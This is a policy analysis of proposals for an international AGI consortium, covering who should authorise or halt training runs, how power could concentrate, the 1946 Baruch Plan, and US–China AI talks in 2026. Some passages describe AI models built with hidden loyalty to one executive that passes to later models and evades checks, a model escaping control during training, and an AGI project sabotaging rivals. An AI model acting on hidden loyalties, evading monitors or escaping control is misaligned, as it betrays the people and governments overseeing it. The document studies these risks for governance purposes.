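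Other proposals in the Institute for Law & AI review concentrate on the authority and leave development to others. They differ in how close it would get to individual projects:

- The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size, as well as the deployment of AI systems.
- Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate, and against products that contained AI from them.
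- Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez proposes an organisation that could issue warnings about dangerous systems, modelled on Interpol's red notices. An arbitration board would hear complaints from AI developers as well as from governments.

The second plan would protect trade secrets better than international inspections, because each country would check its own developers. But its penalty is crude, because Brazil could lose its certificate, and the trade that depended on it, if its regulator made one bad decision about one model. Gutierrez's arbitration board would let the São Paulo group complain directly to an international body, which none of the four designs above allows. Under MIRI's draft agreement, only the government could raise a dispute, and it might have little interest in doing so over one university's project.

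A consortium could also try to separate the roles internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team, independent of the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It also recommends specialised auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight. The team would be quick to set up and would see everything, but it would have the same employer as the engineers. Because that employer could ignore its estimates or cut its budget, the team would be a poor substitute for an outside authority, though it could provide one with useful evidence.

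### Which decisions need an international body

A decision does not have to be international merely because it is important. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, point out that cooperation between countries is complex and costly, and that many AI issues can do without it. They assessed nine areas of policy. Dennis and colleagues used four factors that give states a reason to act together:

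- harm that crosses borders
- the chance that companies will move to the country with the weakest rules
- large differences in governments' ability to regulate
- the need for national systems to work together

They found a strong case for international oversight of compute providers and for cooperation on testing models and monitoring incidents, which are mostly tasks for an inspectorate.

The same factors apply to the five decisions about compute. Authorisation is a good candidate for international control, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere and a company refused in one country could try again in another. Similar reasons support an international power to halt runs. There is less reason for international control over the choice between a biology model and a robotics model, because a poor choice would waste the members' money but leave other countries no worse off, unless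 they were forbidden to make a better one. A consortium with a monopoly would impose that restriction, making even its ordinary research choices an international matter.

### Who should hold each decision

Member governments are best placed to set the limits because they can pass the laws that make a threshold binding, and voters can remove them. Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians openly on the board, arguing that a board of supposedly neutral experts would only hide political influence, since governments would find other ways to exert it. They would also keep those politicians out of decisions about individual programmes, which is right because ministers would favour projects in their own countries.

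Scientific leaders should choose the consortium's projects and divide its compute, within the limits and budget that governments set. They can compare research plans on their merits and change course when one fails. They would be much less suited to deciding whether the consortium's work as a whole was too dangerous to continue, because they would have devoted their careers to it. They would also have no settled science to apply. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that experts disagreed even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and experts still disagree.

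A contracted company would know the most about each run and could act fastest, so it should propose runs, report on them and stop them when its engineers see something wrong. It should not have the final say on whether a run is safe, or any say on a competitor's application. Bostrom's plan leaves more to the company but gives the host government a veto.

Authorisation would then fall to a separate safety body, which should apply the same standard to the consortium as to outsiders. This body would tend to refuse too many projects, because everyone would blame it for approving a project that ended in disaster, while few people would notice the medicines it delayed. Published grounds for refusal, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to independent judges would help correct this. All three would cost little compared with a $4 billion training run.

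The safety body would also need members from countries that do not build frontier AI. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss organisation that works on technology and security, notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. It wants development programmes to treat access to compute as basic infrastructure and developing countries to have a funded seat in global AI governance. Permission would be of little use to the São Paulo group without compute, so the treaty that restricts large runs could also reserve some of the consortium's compute for applicants from developing countries.

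Governments may never choose a single arrangement for all these decisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a patchwork of institutions with different functions. This would make it less likely that one body both developed AI and judged its rivals, but it could also leave no one clearly responsible for stopping a dangerous run. The power to halt runs therefore needs to be clearly assigned, even if the other powers do not.

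The rule for halting a run should differ from the rule for approving one, because a vote among governments could take too long in an emergency. One workable arrangement would let either the laboratory's director or the head of the safety body stop a run immediately, and the run could resume only if the safety body agreed. To keep one official from blocking a project indefinitely, the halt could lapse after 30 days unless the governments confirmed it. MIRI's draft treats emergency changes to its compute limits the same way.

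The division of powers might also have to change as models improve. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory's members to agree in advance on which abilities would trigger extra checks, so that they would not have to redesign its governance during a crisis. For example, scientists might at first approve ordinary runs by themselves, but need the safety body's consent once a model could do a substantial part of AI research. Many of today's models may already be close to such a threshold, so a consortium founded now would probably need the stricter rules from the start.

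## Does a consortium restrain concentrated power or legitimise it?

Dividing decisions among governments, scientists and a safety body would limit each of them but not the consortium as a whole, which might have much better AI than anyone outside it. Supporters expect the member governments to stop one another from abusing that advantage. Sceptics reply that a monopoly removes the rivals who could expose or resist abuse, and that a treaty could make the monopoly look legitimate.

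### How a developer could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how the first organisation to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Its developers would have to write down how the AI should behave. No such document covers every case, so someone must settle unclear cases and approve changes. The project's governing board is the obvious candidate, and it would control the AI if the AI reliably followed the document.

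The AI could then speed up AI research, and the project might soon have systems far beyond human ability. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage rival developers. It might choose to give power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

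They don't claim that this is certain, since progress might stall or competitors might soon catch up. The outcome depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much the project still needs outside suppliers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimated 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, a developer four months ahead would have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page.

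A company building AGI is less likely to become a world government than a national project or a consortium, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights. A consortium would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and might include the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this, so their case for a consortium depends heavily on its members restraining one another.

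### The case for shared control

MacAskill's plan for Forethought compares an international project of mostly democratic countries with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Drawbacks of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government | Less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship; more legitimacy; formal sharing of benefits; perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy; more parties who could leak secrets |
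| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, because a monopoly is more likely; perhaps better security | More concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

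A consortium would spread power compared with an American monopoly but concentrate it compared with several regulated companies, so much of the dispute is about what would happen without one.

MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, for two reasons. Each government would fear losing power to the others, so it would demand checks before joining. Would-be autocrats are also fairly unusual among democratic leaders, so while a single country might happen to elect one, the typical leader in a coalition is much less likely to be an autocrat in waiting.

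This effect could be large. If each of nine governments independently had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least five would do so would be less than one in a thousand. In reality the risks are linked, since a war or a wave of AI-generated propaganda could affect several countries at once. The calculation also assumes equal votes. MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the vote, so the risk for ordinary decisions goes back up to 10%. His argument therefore applies only to decisions that need the consent of several other founders.

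MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a company would be a worse holder of such power. By default, the chief executive or the board and shareholders would control its AI. A chief executive with superhuman advice might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders, a small part of society, would be running something like a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the company's home government to step in eventually, in a hurry and without partners, so they would prefer to design a government project in advance.

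They present this as one consideration among many. Someone who doubts that AI will improve explosively has less reason to prefer a government project to private companies.

### Who would have a vote

MacAskill and Hadshar would give votes only to a coalition of democracies. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This is a weak basis for excluding anyone, because survey answers do not show how a country's government would vote on an international board, and 31% is quite high.

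In their other argument, they measure representation in powers of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds only about one more. They conclude that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including everybody.

That conclusion is sensible, but the same measure makes a consortium look less valuable. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, compared with about 340 million in the United States. Adding the other eight countries therefore slightly more than doubles the number of people represented, while expanding from nine countries to the whole world would increase it slightly more than tenfold. If wider representation matters, the excluded countries have a stronger claim to membership than the eight junior founders. Otherwise, the consortium's main advantage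 over an American project is its internal checks.

MacAskill and Hadshar also want each country's voting power to be weighted and fixed. One vote per country would make a citizen of a country with 3.4 million people count for a hundred times as much as an American. One vote per person would let a government gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent this, but MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the weights could become very unrepresentative over time.

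### What happens when several projects become one

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, carefully analyses how merging Western AGI projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. "Western" mostly means American, because the leading Western developers are in the United States.

A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Some competition also helps safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

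The effect on China is harder to predict. Merging American projects to combine their chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. An American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security, though it could have more staff and buildings to protect if it became larger than the separate projects combined. It would also be a more tempting target, so the most capable attackers might go after it sooner. Davidson and Hadshar think that its model weights would be harder to steal but more people would try, and they aren't sure which effect would be larger.

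They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Companies sell their best models partly because a competitor will take their customers if they don't. A monopoly lacks that incentive, so everyone else would probably get weaker AI later. Fewer outside experts would also be able to spot misconduct. The project would probably be closer to the White House, since a president can give more attention to one developer than to several.

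Rules could reduce these problems. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. Competing companies share their technology because they need customers, while a monopoly would share it only as long as the rules required it to. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

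They conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain and list what could change their minds. For example, separate projects might be impossible to secure, or regulation might fail to slow them down. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably accept much greater concentration of power in exchange for more time to make AI safe.

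Not all of this applies to a multinational consortium. Other governments on the board would dilute the president's influence. A merger across borders might also do more to reduce racing, because a government can regulate competing companies at home but not abroad. But the loss of competition would be just as serious, because customers would still have only one supplier. China might feel more threatened by a consortium that also controlled the chip supply chain, unless it accepted the invitation to join that MacAskill proposes.

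Hadshar co-wrote both this paper and the later argument for a multilateral project, which she and MacAskill also posted online as *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026). The two mostly make different comparisons. The 2024 paper compares one project with several, while the 2026 note compares control of the first AGI project by one government with control by many. A reader could accept both and rank several well-regulated developers first, a consortium second and a national monopoly last. They conflict if AI improves explosively, because the 2026 note then favours a government project over a private one.

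### Coups and secretly loyal AI

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing those people with systems loyal to one person. For example, a chief executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. If the army eventually used those models to control its robots, the chief executive could seize power.

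A single project makes this harder to prevent. Nobody outside it would understand its models well enough to check them, and the project's own tests might rely on AI that was already compromised. An army could use one company's models to monitor another's if there were several developers, but with only one, every system could share the same hidden flaw. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

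International control would not solve this problem by itself, because nine governments could sit on the board and still depend on the same engineers to tell them whether a model was loyal. MacAskill's proposal to split the weights among the founders would make it harder for one government to take a private copy. But it would not help them detect a model that secretly served the contracted company's chief executive, and unless someone detected this, the founders would not know to use their kill switches.

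If a government does centralise AI, Davidson and colleagues want legislators, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee the project. Their model for sharing decisions is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons. Congress cut Britain out of the partnership three years later, so the precedent is not reassuring. They also suggest that countries could check one another by having their own frontier developers and parts of the chip supply chain. A consortium with a monopoly would give its members a joint committee but take away their separate developers.

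*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends protections that a consortium could adopt, though it takes no position on whether to centralise AGI development. Engineers could report dangers through a formal channel, and a representative would keep them anonymous. A separate division would prepare for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. In an American project, an engineer's warning about such an attempt might go to the officials behind it. A consortium could let engineers contact any member government, although this would also create more opportunities for leaks.

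### A public mandate

A national monopoly would carry many of these risks too, but a treaty could add another by making concentrated power easier to use. Suppose the American government ordered a French company to stop training a large model. France could refuse, and many countries would probably support it. If the order instead came from the board of a consortium France had joined, refusing would break a treaty, and France could lose access to chips and AI-related trade.

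Forethought lists greater legitimacy among the advantages of an international project over an American one. Legitimacy can help because public rules give members a standard for judging the strongest country's conduct, and that country would lose some trust by breaking them. But a treaty could give the consortium firm authority over outsiders while leaving its internal checks vague. MacAskill's draft does this in places. For example, it requires approval for large training runs by outsiders but leaves out the kill switches and split model weights meant to protect the smaller founders.

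The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states and prohibited its other members from acquiring such weapons. In return, the five agreed to pursue disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. It was initially set to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The treaty has probably kept several countries from building bombs, but all five recognised states still have nuclear weapons.

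MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement for governing AGI to be temporary. They argue that people will design better institutions once they have had more time to think and can get help from advanced AI. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore ties the deadline for permanent terms to the arrival of AGI, with 2045 as the latest date.

Members could delay this deadline fairly easily. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, but the draft does not specify who would appoint it. The draft's definition of AGI is also demanding, so a government that liked the temporary terms could argue for years that AI still fell short in some kinds of work. The draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline.

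An emergency could also prolong the consortium's power. Davidson and colleagues warn that war, a pandemic or political instability could lead heads of state to deploy AI rapidly under emergency powers, with little oversight. A consortium with a monopoly would itself resemble an emergency measure, because it would restrict everyone else on the grounds that uncontrolled AI is dangerous. That emergency has no obvious end, since each more capable model could bring new dangers. The consortium would also know more about those dangers than anyone outside it.

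A consortium would have little reason to invent an emergency to hold back a competitor if the resulting pause also stopped its own computers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has described such a pause on computing hardware. According to Bitcoinist, he said there would be no practical way to let one device keep running without letting all the others run too. His idea does not fit MAGIC or MacAskill's plan, because both would let the consortium keep working while others are restricted.

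### What the critics are objecting to

Much of the criticism of centralised AI is about company licences or an American project. One of the fullest versions is *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai. It responds to a paper that suggested government standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models.

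Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose AI model will never cause harm, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to use for blackmail. Regulators who want such a guarantee must keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service. The few people with full access then have a large advantage over everyone else. Others will try to steal the model, bribe someone for it or get a job that gives them access to it. They will also want influence over the licensing board, which Howard calls "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

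Howard does not discuss a multinational consortium, but this part of his argument applies to one. A consortium's board could have both access to the full models and the power to refuse permission to competitors. It has also become harder for outsiders to develop frontier models. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million, which he thought many companies and most governments could afford. At $2 per chip-hour, a frontier training run in 2026 costs about 14 times that amount.

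Howard also objects that limits on compute would not work, because people could pool their home computers over the internet. This is a much bigger problem for MAGIC than for MacAskill's treaty, because MAGIC's limit is far lower. If a gaming card is a tenth as fast as an H100, a million of them running constantly at 40% of peak speed could in theory pass MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. They would need about nine and a half months to reach the treaty's limit of 10^27 FLOP, and slow home connections would make it take much longer.

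Other parts of the essay are less convincing. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers use their models internally before release, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a powerful model might escape control even during training. Howard also argued that there was plenty of time, citing an estimate of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which now looks far too low.

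Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, comes closer to criticising a consortium. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between a society that adapts through experiment and competition and one that values stability and control. She thinks many people in AI safety lean too far towards control, for instance by assuming that fewer AI projects would be better. In a note that mentions international projects, she says people usually treat what happens after a single project wins as "a problem to be figured out later".

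MacAskill's temporary treaty fits that description, although he deliberately postpones the question. Toner doesn't reject every joint project. She accepts that AI misuse or takeover could be disastrous and says she has no solution, but she would not consider it a success to avoid those disasters by massively concentrating power.

Other critics think a joint laboratory would be slow or ineffective, which is almost the opposite of fearing that it would become too powerful.

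| Critic | Target | Main complaint | Does it apply to a consortium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Licences for frontier developers | Concentrated power, and limits that would not work | Yes, by extension, if it can restrict outsiders |
| Davidson and Hadshar, for Forethought | A single Western project, mainly American | Concentrated power and less access to AI | Mostly, if it has a monopoly |
| Davidson and colleagues | A single project with a large lead | Higher risk of a coup | Yes, though oversight by allies would help |
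| Toner | The belief that fewer projects are better | Too much central control and no plan for what follows | Yes, she mentions international projects |
| The drafter who called a "CERN for AI" a distraction | Joint laboratories | No power to make companies stop | Yes, but the fear is weakness |
| Bostrom | Projects run by governments | Delay and the exclusion of private investors | Yes, but legitimacy is not the objection |

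The argument that a treaty would legitimise central control combines Howard's fear of a powerful licensing board with MacAskill's claim that an international project would have more legitimacy. The inference is reasonable, but none of these critics, including Howard and Toner, makes it.

### Countries left out of the founding group

Nobody from a developing country seems to have published a direct reply to MacAskill's plan, though people whose countries would have no vote are the most obvious ones to make the argument. The nearest criticism comes from two European countries outside his nine founding countries. Guerreschi, from Italy, calls for a constituent assembly, and ICT4Peace, from Switzerland, calls for a funded seat for developing countries. Neither proposal is a response to MacAskill.

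Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. But the members would also decide which countries were in good standing, and the draft provides no court to review their decisions. A government in India or Nigeria could see this as a serious problem, because members could withdraw the promise during a dispute, when the country would need the protection most.

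A consortium that outsiders fear would be dangerous for its members too. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries afraid of a world government might steal model weights, attack data centres, or neglect safety to catch up. They therefore want outsiders to get major benefits and credible reassurances. Promises are not very credible if the members can cancel them. They would be more credible if an independent court decided which countries were in good standing, or if some of the excluded countries held kill switches.

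### What the dispute turns on

Members can restrain a consortium only if they have some power that it cannot take away. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, while New Zealand has nothing comparable to withhold. Even Dutch influence would decline once the consortium had enough chips or could design its own machines. Members also need independent knowledge of the models to judge when to use any veto they have. Governments, alone or in small groups, could keep their own teams of experts with full access to the models and enough compute to test them.

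The critics' strongest arguments concern monopolies, so they apply much less to a consortium that leaves outsiders free to build. The European laboratory and the partnership of countries outside the United States and China would each add a developer, making the market less concentrated. Someone who shares Howard's fear of concentrated power could consistently support either one, especially if it published its models. MAGIC and MacAskill's treaty are different because they would restrict training by outsiders.

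Supporters of those restrictions want the consortium to have a long enough lead to pause safely, but the same lead would give it power over everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar suggest several compromises. A joint project could do only the main training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could continue to train models but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable ones.

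They also suggest requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap represents about ten months of progress. The leader could still pause for a few months, but its rivals would never be years behind. The rule would also spread dangerous abilities to more organisations, so it would work only if the buyers had strong security.

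The restrictions should also expire on a fixed date, not when a committee decides that AGI has arrived. They could lapse automatically unless most of the smaller members voted to renew them, so that the leading country could not extend them by refusing to negotiate. However, outsiders might stockpile chips and prepare to race as soon as the ban ended. A consortium that had already built superintelligence could also ignore the expiry date unless some of its members, or countries outside it, were still strong enough to enforce it.

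## Would governments join, and could a host country take control?

Governments have seriously negotiated over an international monopoly on a dangerous technology once before. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over in stages to a new international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a United Nations commission, opening with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The talks failed within six months.

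### What Baruch offered

The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee assumed inspections alone would not be enough. The committee therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, run all dangerous facilities and do weapons research. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel treated in a way that experts at the time wrongly believed would make it unusable in bombs.

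Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and made the terms much tougher. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his government's plan.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making and using atomic bombs |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of the process | Their owners destroy them within three months |
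| Punishing violators | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |

In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

### Why the plan failed

The order of the steps favoured the Americans. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and laboratories while the United States was still making bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would have lost little and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards and his own government was asking to see both before committing itself. The order Gromyko proposed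 was just as one-sided, because it required the Americans to disarm almost immediately.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the formal Security Council veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it irrelevant, because a great power that broke the treaty would face the threat of war however the Council voted.

Inspection was a harder problem for the Baruch Plan, because any scheme thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. That gave the Soviets a concrete fear about giving up sovereignty. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to make that sacrifice, but describes it as largely symbolic in arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that similarly concludes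 that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Neither side wanted an agreement enough to take these risks. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought their monopoly gave them diplomatic power. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

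Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing too much from a single case. Several of the differences they list make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. A country with enough bombs to retaliate after an attack gains little from more, while there is no obvious point at which improving AI stops being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe considered today's great powers less directly opposed than those of 1946.

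The order of the steps would matter just as much for an AGI consortium. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, America's partners would pay their share and stop large unapproved training runs. The treaty requires half of the project's compute to be outside the United States but sets no deadline for building it. If the American data centres opened first, the partners could have paid for the project and given up their own large training runs before any of its compute was built outside the United States. The founders could avoid this by opening sites in pairs, one in the United States and one abroad.

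### What might bring the United States in

MacAskill would prefer a few other democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, which would strengthen their bargaining position. Forethought lists what they could offer the United States and what they could threaten. The weaknesses in the last column are this report's own assessment.

| Inducement or threat | How it could work | Main weakness |
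|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Foreign and American experts might prefer a shared project and accept its strict security | Many already work for American companies |
| Chips | Allies could guarantee supplies and expand production | American companies already get most of the world's AI chips |
| Checks on power | Foreign partners could help prevent abuse by one leader | A leader who wanted that power would not want the checks |
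| An embargo | Allies could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, or sell them to China | It would hurt their own firms and invite retaliation |
| A ban on workers or products | Allies could keep their citizens out of American AI projects, or American AI out of their markets | Researchers could emigrate, and firms would lose useful tools |
| A rival project | Allies could build their own AGI | They have far too little compute today |
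| Attacks on data centres | Fear of war could deter the United States from building AGI alone | Close allies are very unlikely to do this |

Cost sharing is another proposed incentive for the United States, but a weak one. The other eight founders would pay only $150 billion towards a $1 trillion training run, while the American government would pay $520 billion for work that private companies now finance. The allies' money would be attractive only if the United States had already decided to build AGI with public money.

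MacAskill responds to doubts about the threats by arguing that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close. A country that expected to lose all its power might take risks that now seem absurd. He adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little.

However, this holds only for a weak version of the plan. Letting eight other governments disable American data centres would be a large concession, and Washington might well refuse it. The United States has most reason to reject the parts of the plan that restrain it. It could also be less willing to share if it believed AGI was close, just as American officials in 1946 valued the atomic bomb partly because no other country had one.

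Leaders sometimes change their minds. In 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think that support from such hard-headed officials may be crucial, and that a crisis can make radical proposals acceptable. Such proposals would still need domestic political support. Truman appointed Baruch, who knew little about atomic energy, largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. A formal treaty on AGI would need the votes of two thirds of the US senators present.

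AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes people for jumping between designs, such as a CERN or an Intelsat for AI, without much discussion of how to get there. MacAskill's list is a partial exception, but it explains more convincingly why the United States might join than why it would accept limits on its own power. Other governments have a simpler reason to join, because the alternative may be an American AGI they have no control over.

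### Whether China can be left out

A consortium could leave China out if it only wanted to build AI, but to hold a worldwide monopoly it would have to keep China from building its own AI, either by agreement or by controlling the supply of chips.

American officials have misjudged a rival's progress before. Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use what it had. One American war plan assumed that the US monopoly on the bomb would most probably last until 1956, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably many years behind in advanced chips. A treaty that depended on his estimate could fail suddenly if he is wrong.

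Excluding a rival also creates a temptation to use force. While the United States had the only atomic bombs, several American generals and journalists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted at least to threaten war. But the public did not want another war, and an attack might have led the Soviets to occupy much of Europe. A consortium with a short lead in AI could face similar pressure to attack, and an excluded China might consider attacking the consortium's data centres.

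MacAskill invites China to join but not as a founder. If China bought all the equity for sale (23%), and every share counted towards the total, the nine founders would still have 67% and could pass any major decision without it. But the United States and China together would have 75%, so under the draft treaty they could overrule all eight other founders. The rule in MacAskill's summary that two thirds of the founders must agree would prevent this, which is another reason to put it in the treaty.

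China might not find membership attractive. One benefit is the right to buy chips at least as good as the H100. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), China can already buy the better H200 under licence, but has ordered few of them while it develops its own chips.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by having the United States and China lead their proposed halt together. This fits the lesson of 1946 better, because a limit on training needs the consent of any country able to break it. However, the halt cannot start until the two rivals agree.

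### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are discussing AI safeguards, but there is no sign that they plan a joint developer. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments also use different names for the dialogue. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

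Bessent explained in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

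Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Reports of the talks mention no proposal for a joint laboratory, shared compute or an international limit on training.

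Trump seems opposed to any multinational AGI consortium. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that the technology's bad elements needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He sounded more open to international rules, but that doesn't mean he would accept foreign inspectors or give other countries a vote over Chinese training runs.

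The United States is moving away from sharing compute. Three days before the meeting, it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that experts said this closed a significant loophole. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

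The incident channel could still be useful groundwork, since governments that cannot agree on what counts as a serious incident are unlikely to agree on when to halt a training run. But building AGI together would require the United States to reverse its current policies on both regulation and chips. An allied consortium without China would avoid only part of that problem, because Trump's objection to regulation also applies to allies.

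### When one country holds half the machines

If the United States did join MacAskill's consortium, half of the project's chips would be on American soil. If the other founders later voted to delay a powerful model, the American government could, without using military force, order the contracted company to continue, forbid it to share the results and deny visas to foreign staff.

Acheson and Lilienthal's committee foresaw a similar danger. It wanted to spread atomic plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no member would be helpless if the authority collapsed. MacAskill's division of compute is much less balanced. If all the consortium's data centres could finish a training run in four months, the American half could finish it alone in eight. The other half would have as many chips, but they might be spread across eight countries, which would make them harder to use together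 for one run.

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States government could take the consortium's model and run it in those companies' data centres. Splitting the consortium's own machines evenly would not prevent this.

International organisations usually get legal protection from their host. American officials, for example, may not enter the UN's headquarters in New York without permission. The United States can still interfere in other ways. In 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him, but a consortium could not move a data centre that took two years to build so easily.

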